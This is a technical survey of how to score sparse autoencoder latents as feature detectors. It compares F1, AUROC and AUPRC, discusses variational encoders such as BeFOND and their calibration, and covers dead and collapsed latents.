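L0 also limits how accurately an autoencoder can detect features. Suppose a sample contains 20 of the dictionary's features, each with one latent. An autoencoder that fires 15 latents will miss at least five of those features, and one that fires 45 will make at least 25 false detections. Plain TopK has this problem on individual samples even when k is right on average, because it allows the same number of firings however many features a sample contains.

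F1 is highest at the L0 where further gains in recall stop making up for the loss of precision. In Chanin's later audit of benchmarks, this L0 was between about 25 and 30 for Matryoshka autoencoders. For the other four kinds of autoencoder, F1 fell as L0 rose throughout the range tested.

Weak occurrences of a feature are the hardest to separate from interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much a feature's strength differs from sample to sample. With more variation, every kind of autoencoder learned more accurate directions, but its latents were worse at detecting when features were present, as measured by F1. They suggest that occasional strong occurrences make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones look like noise.

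### Refitting the threshold

A defender of ranking can reply that a bad threshold is easy to fix. The latent in the earlier example has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If all its correct firings are stronger than 2 and all its false ones are weaker than 1, ignoring values below 1.5 raises precision from 9% to 100% without lowering recall. If correct and false firings have the same distribution of strengths, no threshold raises precision. F1 with the threshold at zero is 0.17 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a latent with a bad threshold from one that fires just as strongly on something other than its feature.

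This is a good objection to using F1 alone, but AUROC barely distinguishes the two cases either. It is 0.995 when a higher threshold would solve the problem and 0.990 when no threshold would. A better test is to compute F1 both at a threshold of zero and at the best threshold, choosing the best threshold on one set of labeled data and testing it on another. In this example, the best F1 is 0.995 in the first case and only 0.17 in the second.

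Refitting requires labels for every feature, and researchers use sparse autoencoders partly because they don't have such labels. A dictionary may have thousands of latents, and a researcher can label data for only a few. The rest will keep the thresholds they had after training, so anyone who reads a list of active latents will see all their false firings. Refitting a threshold for detection also doesn't change the reconstruction unless the researcher changes what the decoder receives. Raising the threshold can remove false firings, but recovering missed occurrences requires the pre-activations, because the latent's output is zero at every missed occurrence.

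F1 has weaknesses even with a good threshold. It depends on prevalence, so the test data must have a realistic share of inputs with the feature. On a balanced sample, the latent with 9% precision would have an F1 of 0.99, and a latent that fired on everything would have an F1 of 0.67. F1 also fixes the relative importance of false alarms and misses without regard to their actual consequences. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria. The first criterion is that the correct probabilities give the best expected score, and the second is that the measure is either purely statistical or accounts properly for the consequences of errors.

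### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve is a compromise between scoring the ranking and scoring the firing. It plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarizes precision over all levels of recall. A common estimate is average precision:

average precision = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁)Pₖ

Here Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall at the k-th threshold, counting from highest to lowest, and R₀ is 0. In the ten-input example from the first section, recall rises by 1/4 at each of the thresholds 3.0, 2.1, 0.4 and 0, where precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 2/5. Average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.4)/4, or about 0.79.

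Like AUROC, AUPRC doesn't depend on where the latent's own threshold lies among its positive values. But false firings affect AUPRC much more than AUROC when the feature is rare. In the two cases above, average precision is 0.99 if the false firings are weaker than the correct ones and about 0.09 if they are equally strong.

A drawback of AUPRC is that, unlike AUROC, it depends on prevalence. In the ten-input example, replacing each input that lacks the feature with a hundred copies lowers the average precision from 0.79 to 0.51. A random ranking has an expected AUPRC about equal to the prevalence. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, notes that a perfect ranking still scores 1. The study uses average precision to select models and also reports AUROC.

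### Is AUPRC better for rare classes?

Many researchers recommend AUPRC whenever one class is much rarer than the other. Mihelich et al. (2024), in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs*, derive limits on each area given the other and show that a good AUROC doesn't imply a high AUPRC when data are imbalanced. They conclude that AUPRC is sometimes more informative. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, studied three datasets in which fewer than 3% of cases were positive, including one on credit card fraud. They argue that AUROC can hide important differences between classifiers when false alarms and misses aren't equally harmful. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, also consider AUROC insufficient for imbalanced clinical data, but they recommend reporting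 F1 and separate results for each class.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule. They found 424 papers that state it, 167 of them without a citation. Of the 257 that do cite something, 135 cite no paper that actually makes the claim. McDermott and colleagues also proved that, when there are no ties,

AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

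AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[F(t)/Q(t)]

Here t is the score of a random input with the feature, F(t) is the share of inputs without the feature that score above t, and Q(t) is the share of all inputs that score above t. Apart from the constant 1 − π, the formulas differ only in the division by Q(t). Q(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so errors there affect AUPRC most.

For example, suppose that two of ten inputs have the feature and rank second and last. Moving either one up one place raises the AUROC by 1/16. But moving the higher one to first place raises average precision from 0.35 to 0.60, while moving the lower one to ninth place raises it only to 0.36. This difference would exist at any prevalence. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the measures by how much harm each kind of error does. AUPRC suits searches in which only the top results matter and false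 positives are especially harmful, while AUROC suits screening, where a missed case is worse, and comparisons made before anyone knows how harmful each error is.

They also warn that AUPRC can favor groups in which positives are more common. They prove that, under certain assumptions, when positives become rare enough in one group, the correction that most improves AUPRC involves only examples from the other group. Similarly, if a feature is common in computer code and rare in ordinary prose, choosing a latent by AUPRC may favor one that works well on code, even if another works better on prose.

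Two other papers defend AUROC more directly. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers at positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed the same, but its AUPRC changed drastically. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 at a ratio of 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. Van Calster and colleagues write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", because it is meant to measure only how well a model separates the two classes. They agree that good separation isn't enough to show that a model is useful.

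Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC for people who care mainly about the top of the ranking. It covers only the part of the ROC curve below some false positive rate, 10% in their example, and doesn't depend on prevalence. For a feature on 0.1% of tokens, 10% would be far too lenient, since a false positive rate of 1% makes ten out of eleven firings wrong. The limit would have to be closer to 0.01%, so the right limit would depend on prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues raise a similar objection to partial AUROC in medicine.

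AUROC's defenders are right that rarity alone doesn't make it a bad measure. But when someone reads active latents as a description of an input, every false firing adds a false statement to that description, and this is the kind of situation for which McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC. AUPRC is then better than AUROC for choosing between latents for the same feature on the same data. It is poor for comparing latents for different features, because even a random ranking scores higher when the feature is common. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the score of a random ranking, dividing by it, and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1, but none of these removed the effect of prevalence.

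## The case for a probability from a variational encoder

Choosing a good threshold for a latent requires labels, and neither AUROC nor F1 indicates how likely a particular firing is to be right. If an encoder gave the correct probability that a feature is present, users would know how likely each firing is to be right and could choose a threshold without labels. Flagging every input above 50% makes the fewest errors, and if a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the best cutoff is 10%. The sum of the probabilities over many inputs would also estimate how many of them contain the feature.

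### The exact posterior

The argument starts from Bayes' rule. Let π be the prevalence of the feature, and let L(*a*) be the likelihood ratio, which is the density of the activation vector *a* among inputs with the feature divided by its density among inputs without it. The posterior, the probability of the feature given the activations, is

P(feature | *a*) = πL(*a*) / (πL(*a*) + 1 − π)

If π and L are correct, this probability is calibrated, because the fraction of inputs with the same activations that have the feature equals the posterior.

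The posterior also gives the best possible ranking. It increases with L(*a*), so it puts inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no rule has a higher true positive rate than a likelihood-ratio threshold with the same false positive rate. If a rival rule has the same false positive rate as the rule "flag if L is above c", then among inputs without the feature, those that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags are as common as those that only the rival flags. L is above c for the first group and at most c for the second, so among inputs with the feature, the first group is at least as common as the second. The likelihood-ratio rule therefore has at least as high a true positive rate. This holds for every c, so the posterior's ROC curve is never below another detector's, and its AUROC is the highest possible.

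For example, suppose a feature with a prevalence of 10% adds 2 to a measurement *a* whose noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior probability *p* that the feature is present is given by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = log(1/9) + 2*a* − 2. A measurement of 2 gives a probability of 45%, and a measurement of 3 gives 86%. This probability has an AUROC of 0.92, the highest possible for a detector that uses only this measurement. The raw measurement has the same AUROC but isn't a probability.

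Calibration is the easier of the two properties to lose. If the encoder assumed a prevalence of 1%, the log-odds of every input would fall by the same amount. The ranking wouldn't change, but a measurement of 2 would get a probability of 7% instead of 45%. Errors in L can also damage the ranking. In a network with superposition, L depends on every other feature that might have produced the same activations, so computing it requires a model of them all.

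### The variational objective

If each of K latents can be on or off, the exact posterior is a sum over 2ᴷ combinations. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 10⁴⁹³² of them. Variational inference replaces the sum with an optimization. It considers only a simple family of distributions q(z) over the latents and looks for the one that minimizes the free energy:

F = E_q[−log p(*a* | z)] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

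The expectation is the reconstruction term, which measures how poorly each combination of latents accounts for the activations, averaged over combinations weighted by their probability under q. With normal noise, it is a squared error plus a constant. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the prior p(z), the model's distribution over the latents without any information about the input. The KL term is zero when q equals the prior and grows as q moves away, so turning on a latent has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset the increase in the KL term.

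The connection with the posterior comes from writing the free energy in another way:

F = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | *a*)) − log p(*a*)

Since log p(*a*) doesn't depend on q, any change in q that lowers the free energy brings q closer to the exact posterior by the same amount. This is the main reason to treat a variational encoder's outputs as probabilities. Vafaii and colleagues point out that the identity holds whether an encoder produces q in one pass or a procedure refines q separately for each input. However, q can reach the exact posterior only if the chosen family contains it. Many methods multiply the KL term by a weight β, and the identity holds only when β = 1.

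### Which output to use as the detection score

Variational encoders differ in the distribution that they give each latent:

| Distribution | Outputs for each latent | Detection score | A presence probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean μ, variance σ² | μ | No |
| Spike-and-slab | Gate probability ω, mean μ, variance σ² | ω | Yes, if the model is right |
| Bernoulli | Probability r | r | Yes, if the model is right |

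In the Gaussian case, the prior is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the KL term for each latent is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). The mean can rank inputs, but it measures strength and can be negative or greater than 1, so it isn't the probability that the feature is present. The probability that the latent is positive doesn't work either, because a latent that has learned nothing about the input has mean 0 and variance 1. It is therefore positive with probability 50%, even if the feature occurs on only 0.1% of tokens. A normal distribution assigns no probability to exactly zero, so no part of the output represents the absence of the feature.

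A spike-and-slab distribution adds that missing part. The latent is exactly zero with probability 1 − ω (the spike) and otherwise comes from a normal distribution (the slab). Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, use this kind of encoder to recover hidden quantities from indirect measurements, such as an image from a CT scan. If ρ is the prior probability that a latent is on, the KL term for each latent is

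(ω/2)(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) + ω log(ω/ρ) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − ρ))

The part in μ and σ² is the Gaussian penalty, scaled by the probability that the latent is on. The rest penalizes gate probabilities that differ from ρ. For detection, ω is a better score than the latent's average value, ωμ, which mixes presence with strength. A latent with a 90% chance of strength 1 and a latent with a 10% chance of strength 9 both average 0.9. But spike-and-slab encoders are harder to train, because a random on-or-off choice has no gradient. Someone also has to choose ρ, although Solomon and colleagues learn it during training.

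A Bernoulli latent is either on or off, and the encoder gives the probability r that it is on. The length of the latent's direction fixes its strength, so the model cannot represent a weak occurrence of a feature. In both this case and the spike-and-slab case, the probability that the latent is on is a presence probability for a feature only if the latent corresponds to that feature.

### How BeFOND works

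BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues released in October 2026, is the most developed attempt to give the latents of a sparse autoencoder presence probabilities. It has a dictionary but no trained encoder. In its generative model, each latent is on with its own prior probability πᵢ, independently of the others, and the activations are the sum of the directions of the latents that are on, plus normal noise:

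*a* = Dz + noise

The approximating distribution q also treats the latents as independent, with probabilities rᵢ. If the noise has a variance of 1 and dᵢ is the direction of latent i, the free energy, apart from a constant, is

F = ½‖*a* − Dr‖² + ½ Σ ‖dᵢ‖² rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) + β Σ [rᵢ log(rᵢ/πᵢ) + (1 − rᵢ) log((1 − rᵢ)/(1 − πᵢ))]

The squared error compares the activations with the average reconstruction. The sum of rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) terms penalizes uncertainty, most heavily when a latent's probability is 50%. It is needed because an average reconstruction can be accurate even when every individual combination of latents is wrong. The last sum is the KL term. For a feature with a prior probability of 0.2%, raising r to 1 increases this sum by log 500, or about 6.2, when β = 1.

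To process an input, BeFOND starts each latent at its prior probability and repeatedly adjusts its log-odds, uᵢ:

change in uᵢ = dᵢ·*a* − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ)rⱼ − β(uᵢ − prior log-odds)

The product dᵢ·*a* measures how far the activations extend in the latent's direction. Subtracting half the squared length of dᵢ sets the threshold, because adding a vector of fixed length improves the fit only if the activations extend more than halfway along it. The sum over the other latents removes the evidence they already account for. The last term pulls the latent toward its prior.

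Ordinary gradient descent would multiply the whole change by rᵢ(1 − rᵢ), so a latent with a probability of 0.1% would move about a thousand times more slowly. BeFOND cancels this factor by using the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution. It also learns the dictionary with a natural gradient. Few inputs contain a rare feature, so ordinary gradient descent improves the feature's direction slowly, and the natural gradient can compensate for this.

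### Explaining away

Subtracting other latents' contributions produces an effect called explaining away, in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with a lawn that may be wet from rain or from a sprinkler, each with a prior probability of 10%. Either one adds 2 to the lawn's wetness, and rain also adds 3 to the roof's wetness. The noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1.05.

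Suppose the lawn measures 2 and the roof measures 1.5, halfway between the values expected with and without rain. The roof then favors neither possibility, and rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 29%. If the roof measures 3 instead, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%, even though the lawn is as wet as before. The table compares the exact posterior with BeFOND, run until it converges with the prior held fixed, and with the best encoder that computes each probability from a single projection:

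| | Rain, neutral roof | Sprinkler, neutral roof | Rain, wet roof | Sprinkler, wet roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.961 | 0.033 |
| BeFOND | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| Single projection | 0.218 | 0.139 | 0.958 | 0.064 |

A projection is a weighted sum of the measurements, with the same weights for every input. The fitted encoder for the sprinkler gives the roof a negative weight, so a wet roof correctly lowers the sprinkler's probability. But on the neutral roof, the same weight makes the encoder's probability for the sprinkler less than half the true value. Averaged over all inputs, the KL divergence from the exact posterior is 0.0085 for BeFOND and 0.0216 for the single-projection encoder.

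Vafaii and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. Suppose that the data follow the Bernoulli model above and that a latent's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other latent's direction. Then no function of one fixed projection, however complicated, equals the latent's exact posterior on every input. With two latents, the gradient of the first latent's log-odds with respect to the activations is

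d₁ + [s(v − d₁·d₂) − s(v)]d₂

where s is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and v is the log-odds of the other latent if latent 1 is off. The bracket is near zero when the other latent is clearly on or clearly off, and it matters when the other latent is in doubt. The direction in which the probability rises fastest therefore changes from input to input. For a function of one projection, that direction never changes.

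The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover plain TopK, where each latent's firing depends on all the pre-activations. Combined with the likelihood-ratio argument, the result also implies that a single-projection encoder can't achieve the best possible AUROC. To do so, its score would have to rank all inputs in the same order as the posterior. The posterior would then be a function of that score, which the proposition rules out.

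However, the proposition doesn't give the size of the loss, which can be tiny for ranking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's supervised probes ranked the features of SynthSAEBench almost perfectly, even though a linear probe also uses a single projection. When features are that easy to rank, explaining away can improve decisions and probabilities but hardly affects AUROC.

### BeFOND's detection results

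Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on a version of SynthSAEBench with one latent for each of the 16,384 features. They matched latents to features one to one, counted a latent as firing when its probability exceeded 50%, and averaged F1 over the rarest quarter of the features. The last column gives results for autoencoders with measures against latents that never fire, a decaying learning rate and a new target for L0:

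| Method | Rare-feature F1 | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.952 | |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.824 | |
| Mean-field | 0.726 | |
| ReLU | 0.524 | |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.846 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.585 |
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.729 |

The modified versions make for a fairer comparison. In the original JumpReLU autoencoder, for example, about half the latents never fired. With the modified versions, BeFOND's lead over the best alternative is about 0.11, instead of 0.55 over the original Matryoshka autoencoder. The data also suited BeFOND a little better than the standard benchmark would have, because these runs didn't scale a child feature's strength with its parent's. This made strengths more uniform and so closer to BeFOND's assumption that each feature has only one strength.

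The mean-field method is a useful control because it also gives each latent an independent presence probability and refines it over many steps, but learns its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimizer. Its lower score shows that a presence probability isn't enough to detect rare features well. Explaining away, in which latents suppress one another, seems to help BeFOND learn its dictionary. In a test with strongly overlapping features, adding these interactions raised the average match between learned and true directions from 0.28 to 0.69.

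The results on a language model are closer. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and other methods on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, then tested how well the best single latent detected the concept in each of 113 classification tasks. They used logistic regression to turn the latent's value into a classification. With only one latent, the regression can reverse the ranking of examples but not otherwise change it, so the AUROC measures how well the latent ranks them.

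| Latents | BeFOND accuracy | Better of BatchTopK and Matryoshka | BeFOND AUROC | BatchTopK AUROC | Matryoshka AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.798 | 0.794 |
| 65,536 | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| 131,072 | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.799 |
| 524,288 | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.799 |

BeFOND had the highest accuracy and F1 at every width, with F1 rising from 0.765 to 0.784. The AUROC rankings varied with width. BatchTopK led at 16,384 and 131,072 latents, Matryoshka at 65,536, and BeFOND at 524,288, where its margin of 0.002 was smaller than the variation between training runs. With five latents per task instead of one, BatchTopK had the highest AUROC of the compared methods at every width. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

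BeFOND's AUROC may be lower partly because the test sets every probability below 50% to zero, so an input with a probability of 40% ties with one at 1%. This discards some of the information that a presence probability is supposed to provide. The mean-field latents probably had little gradation left and acted almost like switches. At each of the four widths, the method's accuracy and AUROC were equal to three decimal places (0.761, 0.757, 0.754 and 0.751), as they would be for a latent that takes only two values when the classes are balanced.

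### Gaussian noise and TopK

The main evidence against variational encoders comes from Baker and Li, who combined Gaussian latents with TopK. In the 2025 version of their paper, they reported that the variational autoencoder did worse than an ordinary TopK autoencoder on most measures and had many more latents that never fired. They attributed this to the KL term. They also interpreted the model's better score on a test of removing spurious correlations as a sign that its latents were less entangled.

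The current version has a stronger design and explains the poor 2025 results differently. Its main comparisons use 13 training runs per configuration, with different random seeds, on Pythia-70M. Baker and Li also added a null model, which is a TopK autoencoder that has a penalty on its squared latent values but no variational part. The original model had fixed the variance at 1, where the Gaussian KL term reduces to ½μ², and its released configuration didn't sample, so it was an ordinary autoencoder with a squared penalty. Once Baker and Li matched details such as the scale of the initial weights, the original model didn't differ significantly from the null model on any of four measures. The 2025 results are therefore not evidence about probabilistic latents.

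The current version also withdraws the argument from spurious correlations. Removing a few latents selectively is easier when fewer are active, so Baker and Li reduced the number of active latents in the ordinary dictionary to match the variational model. The variational model still scored 0.082 higher on spurious correlations, but 0.085 lower on a related test.

Real sampling made reconstruction much worse. The ordinary TopK autoencoder explained 90% of the variance in the activations. With sampling, this fell to 25% when the noise had an initial standard deviation of 0.61, and to 75% at 0.05, the smallest value the code allowed. The KL term accounted for little of the drop. In one comparison, sampling lowered the explained variance by 57 percentage points, and removing the KL term recovered only 2 of them.

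The cause was that the model adds noise to each latent before choosing the 256 largest values. Pre-activations near the cutoff are so close together that even the smallest noise was at least 80 times the typical gap between them. In one trained model, 71% of the latents selected on a sampled pass weren't among the 256 with the highest means, and 24% had a mean of zero, so they fired only because of noise. Two passes over the same token shared, on average, 10.9% of the latents selected in either pass, compared with 6.7% by chance. Such latents are poor detectors because whether they fire depends more on the noise than on the input.

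With JumpReLU, the noise instead changed how many latents fired, which ranged from 122 to 331 per input against a target of 256. Where the number stayed near the target, the selection was much more stable, with an overlap of about 0.71, but the autoencoder explained at most 79% of the variance, compared with 92% without noise.

Baker and Li tested one layer, one dictionary size and one target for L0, and their results mainly concern reconstruction and the choice of latents. The results are strong evidence against adding Gaussian noise before TopK, but they have little bearing on BeFOND, which computes its averages exactly instead of sampling. Baker and Li suggest placing the randomness in the decision to turn a latent on, or using a prior that gives zero some probability, such as the spike-and-slab.

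*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu, He and Wipf, 2025) introduces VAEase, another way to avoid the problem. VAEase samples the latents and then multiplies them by a gate, so a closed gate removes both the noise and the value. The number of active latents can also vary between inputs. Lu and colleagues report sparser latents than comparable autoencoders without a loss in reconstruction, including on language model activations. This is good evidence that variational training and sparsity are compatible, but reconstruction can't show whether the latents give correct presence probabilities.

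### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Vafaii and colleagues report no measure of calibration for BeFOND, on either the synthetic data or Gemma. With the synthetic data's million labeled test samples, one could easily check calibration by grouping a latent's outputs by probability and counting how often its feature was present in each group. F1 doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on whether each probability is above or below 50%.

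There are good reasons to expect errors. The most basic is that independent latents can't represent competing explanations. Suppose that two features have the same direction, that each has a prevalence of 10%, and that each adds 4 to a measurement with a noise standard deviation of 1. The measurement is 4. Almost certainly one feature is present and the other is absent, but the measurement can't show which. The exact posterior is:

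| Features present | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 49.9% |
| Only feature 2 | 49.9% |
| Neither | 0.15% |
| Both | 0.002% |

Each feature should therefore get a probability of about 50%. But q treats the latents as independent, so giving each one 50% would give "neither" and "both" 25% each. The free energy heavily penalizes these unlikely combinations, and it is lowest when one feature has a probability of 99.7% and the other 0.004%. Swapping the two features gives an equally good solution, so a slight difference in their priors or starting values decides which one gets the high probability. If the encoder always gives 99.7% to feature 1, that feature will be present in only half of those cases.

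This is an extreme case, since no method could tell the two features apart by their directions. The same error is milder in the rain example, where all four of BeFOND's probabilities are further from 50% than the exact ones. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with β = 1 and a fixed prior, BeFOND comes closer to the exact posterior on average than any single-projection encoder if the directions don't interact too strongly. When all directions have the same length, a length below two standard deviations of the noise is enough. In the two-feature case, the length is four standard deviations. They note that with stronger interactions the free energy can have several local minima, one for each competing explanation. They leave pairwise dependencies between latents to future work.

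Reweighting the KL term also changes the probabilities. If q is unrestricted, minimizing the free energy with weight β on that term gives a distribution proportional to the prior times the 1/β power of the likelihood. For a feature with a prevalence of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 81, the correct odds are 81/9, which gives a probability of 90%. With β = 2, the likelihood ratio becomes 9 and the probability 50%. With β = 0.5, they become 6,561 and 99.9%. For an isolated feature, β doesn't change the ranking, so the error doesn't show up in AUROC. BeFOND's main synthetic runs used β = 1.6, and its runs on Gemma used 1 or 1.5.

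BeFOND's rolling prior probably has a larger effect. After each update, the new probabilities become the prior for the next one. This would be reasonable if each update used a new observation of the same scene, but BeFOND uses the same activations every time and so counts the same evidence repeatedly. For an isolated latent in the synthetic runs, the log-odds after T updates are

u = prior log-odds + (T/β) log L

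A feature with a prevalence of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 3 has a correct probability of 25%, but after ten updates with β = 1 the formula gives 99.98%. The main synthetic test used 200 updates with β = 1.6, which would count the evidence 125 times. This multiple isn't exact for overlapping latents, because they change one another's evidence between updates. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure isn't ordinary conditioning on one observation.

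With so many updates, an isolated latent's probability ends near 0 or 1 depending mainly on whether its likelihood ratio is below or above 1, and its prior hardly matters. The prior also wasn't set to match the prevalence. In the main synthetic runs, Vafaii and colleagues capped the average starting probability at 0.03%, while the benchmark's average prevalence is about 0.2%. These choices may help BeFOND find features. Probabilities close to 1 are only slightly too high when nearly all firings are right, as on the synthetic data, but they would be much too high for an ambiguous input.

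Even an exact posterior would be miscalibrated if the model of the data were wrong. BeFOND assumes features occur independently, but many features imply others. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of inputs and golden retrievers in 1%. In an input that clearly contains a dog, the prior probability of a golden retriever should be 10%. If the remaining evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, the correct probability is 50%. A model with independent latents would start from 1% and give 8%.

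## Why some features score near chance

A latent can carry information about a feature and still have an AUROC near 0.5. Most latents are zero on most inputs, and when an input with the feature and an input without it both score zero, AUROC counts the tie as half a point. A latent that misses most occurrences of a feature will therefore score near 0.5 even if it fires only when the feature is present.

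### How ties pull the score toward 0.5

Let r be the latent's recall, f its false positive rate, and A the AUROC among only those inputs on which it fires. For a random input with the feature and a random input without it, there are four possibilities:

| The latent fires on | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | rf | A |
| Only the input with the feature | r(1 − f) | 1 |
| Only the input without the feature | (1 − r)f | 0 |
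| Neither input | (1 − r)(1 − f) | 1/2 |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives

AUROC = 1/2 + (r − f)/2 + rf(A − 1/2)

In the ten-input example, the latent fires on three of the four inputs with the feature, at 3.0, 2.1 and 0.4, and on one of the six without it, at 0.9. So r is 3/4, f is 1/6 and A is 2/3, and the formula gives 1/2 + 7/24 + 1/48 = 0.8125, as before.

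Since A is between 0 and 1, AUROC must be between (1 − f)/2 and (1 + r)/2. An AUROC of 0.9 therefore requires a recall of at least 80%. A latent with 10% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% scores only about 0.55, even though about 91% of its firings are correct if the feature has a prevalence of 1%. At the same prevalence, a latent that fires on 55% of inputs with the feature and 45% of inputs without it also scores 0.55 if the strength of its firings is uninformative, but only about 1% of its firings are correct. Because such different latents can have the same AUROC, anyone who reports a low score should also report r and f.

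A low score can be correct even for a latent that looks precise. Latent 946 in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* fired on very few events overall, but its AUROC of 0.601 implies, by the limit above, that it fired on at least 20% of the clean events. However, its advantage almost disappeared on matched events, which suggests that it wasn't a partial detector of clean events.

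### Latents that never fire, or hardly ever

A dead latent never fires, so r and f are both zero and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every feature. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained autoencoders with identical settings on different models. Almost no latents were dead for the language model GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure.

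They trace the difference to the average activation vector, μ. Before training, the pre-activation of a latent with encoder weights *w* is

*w*·*a* = *w*·μ + *w*·(*a* − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, so if it is negative enough, no input can bring the pre-activation above zero. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. In a ReLU autoencoder tested on 100,000 inputs, the probability that a latent starts out dead is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 1 in 100,000 when γ is 1, and 39% when γ is 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. The probability can't exceed 50%, because half the latents point toward μ. TopK leaves more latents dead, because those most aligned with μ are selected on every input. On AlphaFold3, 98% of latents were dead at the start, and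 subtracting μ from the activations reduced this to under 5%.

The pre-activation of a dead latent still varies between inputs, so it can rank them. But a latent that has been dead from the start gets no training signal unless the training method adds one for dead latents. Without that signal, its direction stays random and its ranking is of little use.

Dead latents mainly affect scores when researchers pair latents with features by direction. Researchers who instead choose the latent with the highest AUROC would rarely select a dead one, although dead latents still leave fewer working latents to choose from.

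Latents that fire very rarely are a related problem. In Baker and Li's ordinary TopK autoencoders, over 99% of latents fired at least once in a million tokens, but 75% fired on less than 1.25% of tokens. Latents that fire this rarely can cover a rare feature, but they miss most instances of a common one. If a feature is present on 25% of tokens, a latent that fires on 1.25% of tokens has a recall of at most 5%, so its AUROC can't exceed 0.525.

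### Variational latents that collapse to the prior

A variational latent collapses when its encoder outputs the prior for every input. Every input then gets the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A constant probability equal to the feature's prevalence would still be calibrated.

The KL term causes latents to collapse by pulling every latent toward the prior. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) describes how this collapse reinforces itself. As a Gaussian latent's standard deviation rises toward 1, its value under the prior, noise hides more of the information in the latent's mean. The decoder then relies on the latent less, so the reconstruction term opposes the KL term less. Demisse gives the decoder less noise without changing the KL term. This reduced the number of collapsed latents from 16 to 1 on a dataset of handwritten digits and from 13 to 0 on one of handwritten characters.

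In the linear model of *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022), a direction collapses when its variance in the data is at most βη², where β is the weight on the KL term and η² is the noise variance the decoder assumes, so the weakest directions collapse first. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar condition for the whole model, which collapses when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest variance in any direction of the data. An isolated feature with strength 1 and prevalence π contributes variance π(1 − π), which is 0.09 at 10% prevalence but only 0.001 at 0.1%. Rare features would therefore be among the first to lose their latents in such a model.

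A nearly collapsed latent can still hold some information. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, used the latents of variational autoencoders to classify small images. Adding the nearly collapsed latents didn't help until all latents had the same scale, because their means varied so little. After rescaling, adding them improved accuracy slightly. AUROC doesn't depend on scale, so a latent like this may score above 0.5.

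Some latents collapse only on inputs that lack a feature. Their variance is near 1 on those inputs and near 0 when the feature is present. The variance of these latents can be a useful detection score, and ranking inputs by the mean alone might miss the feature.

### Too few latents, and features rarely seen in training

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as a choice of which features get latents. In the simplest version, an input with a given feature adds 1 to the loss if the feature has no latent and a smaller amount λ if it has one. A latent for a feature with prevalence π therefore reduces the average loss by π(1 − λ). With N latents, the loss is lowest when each of the N most common features gets one.

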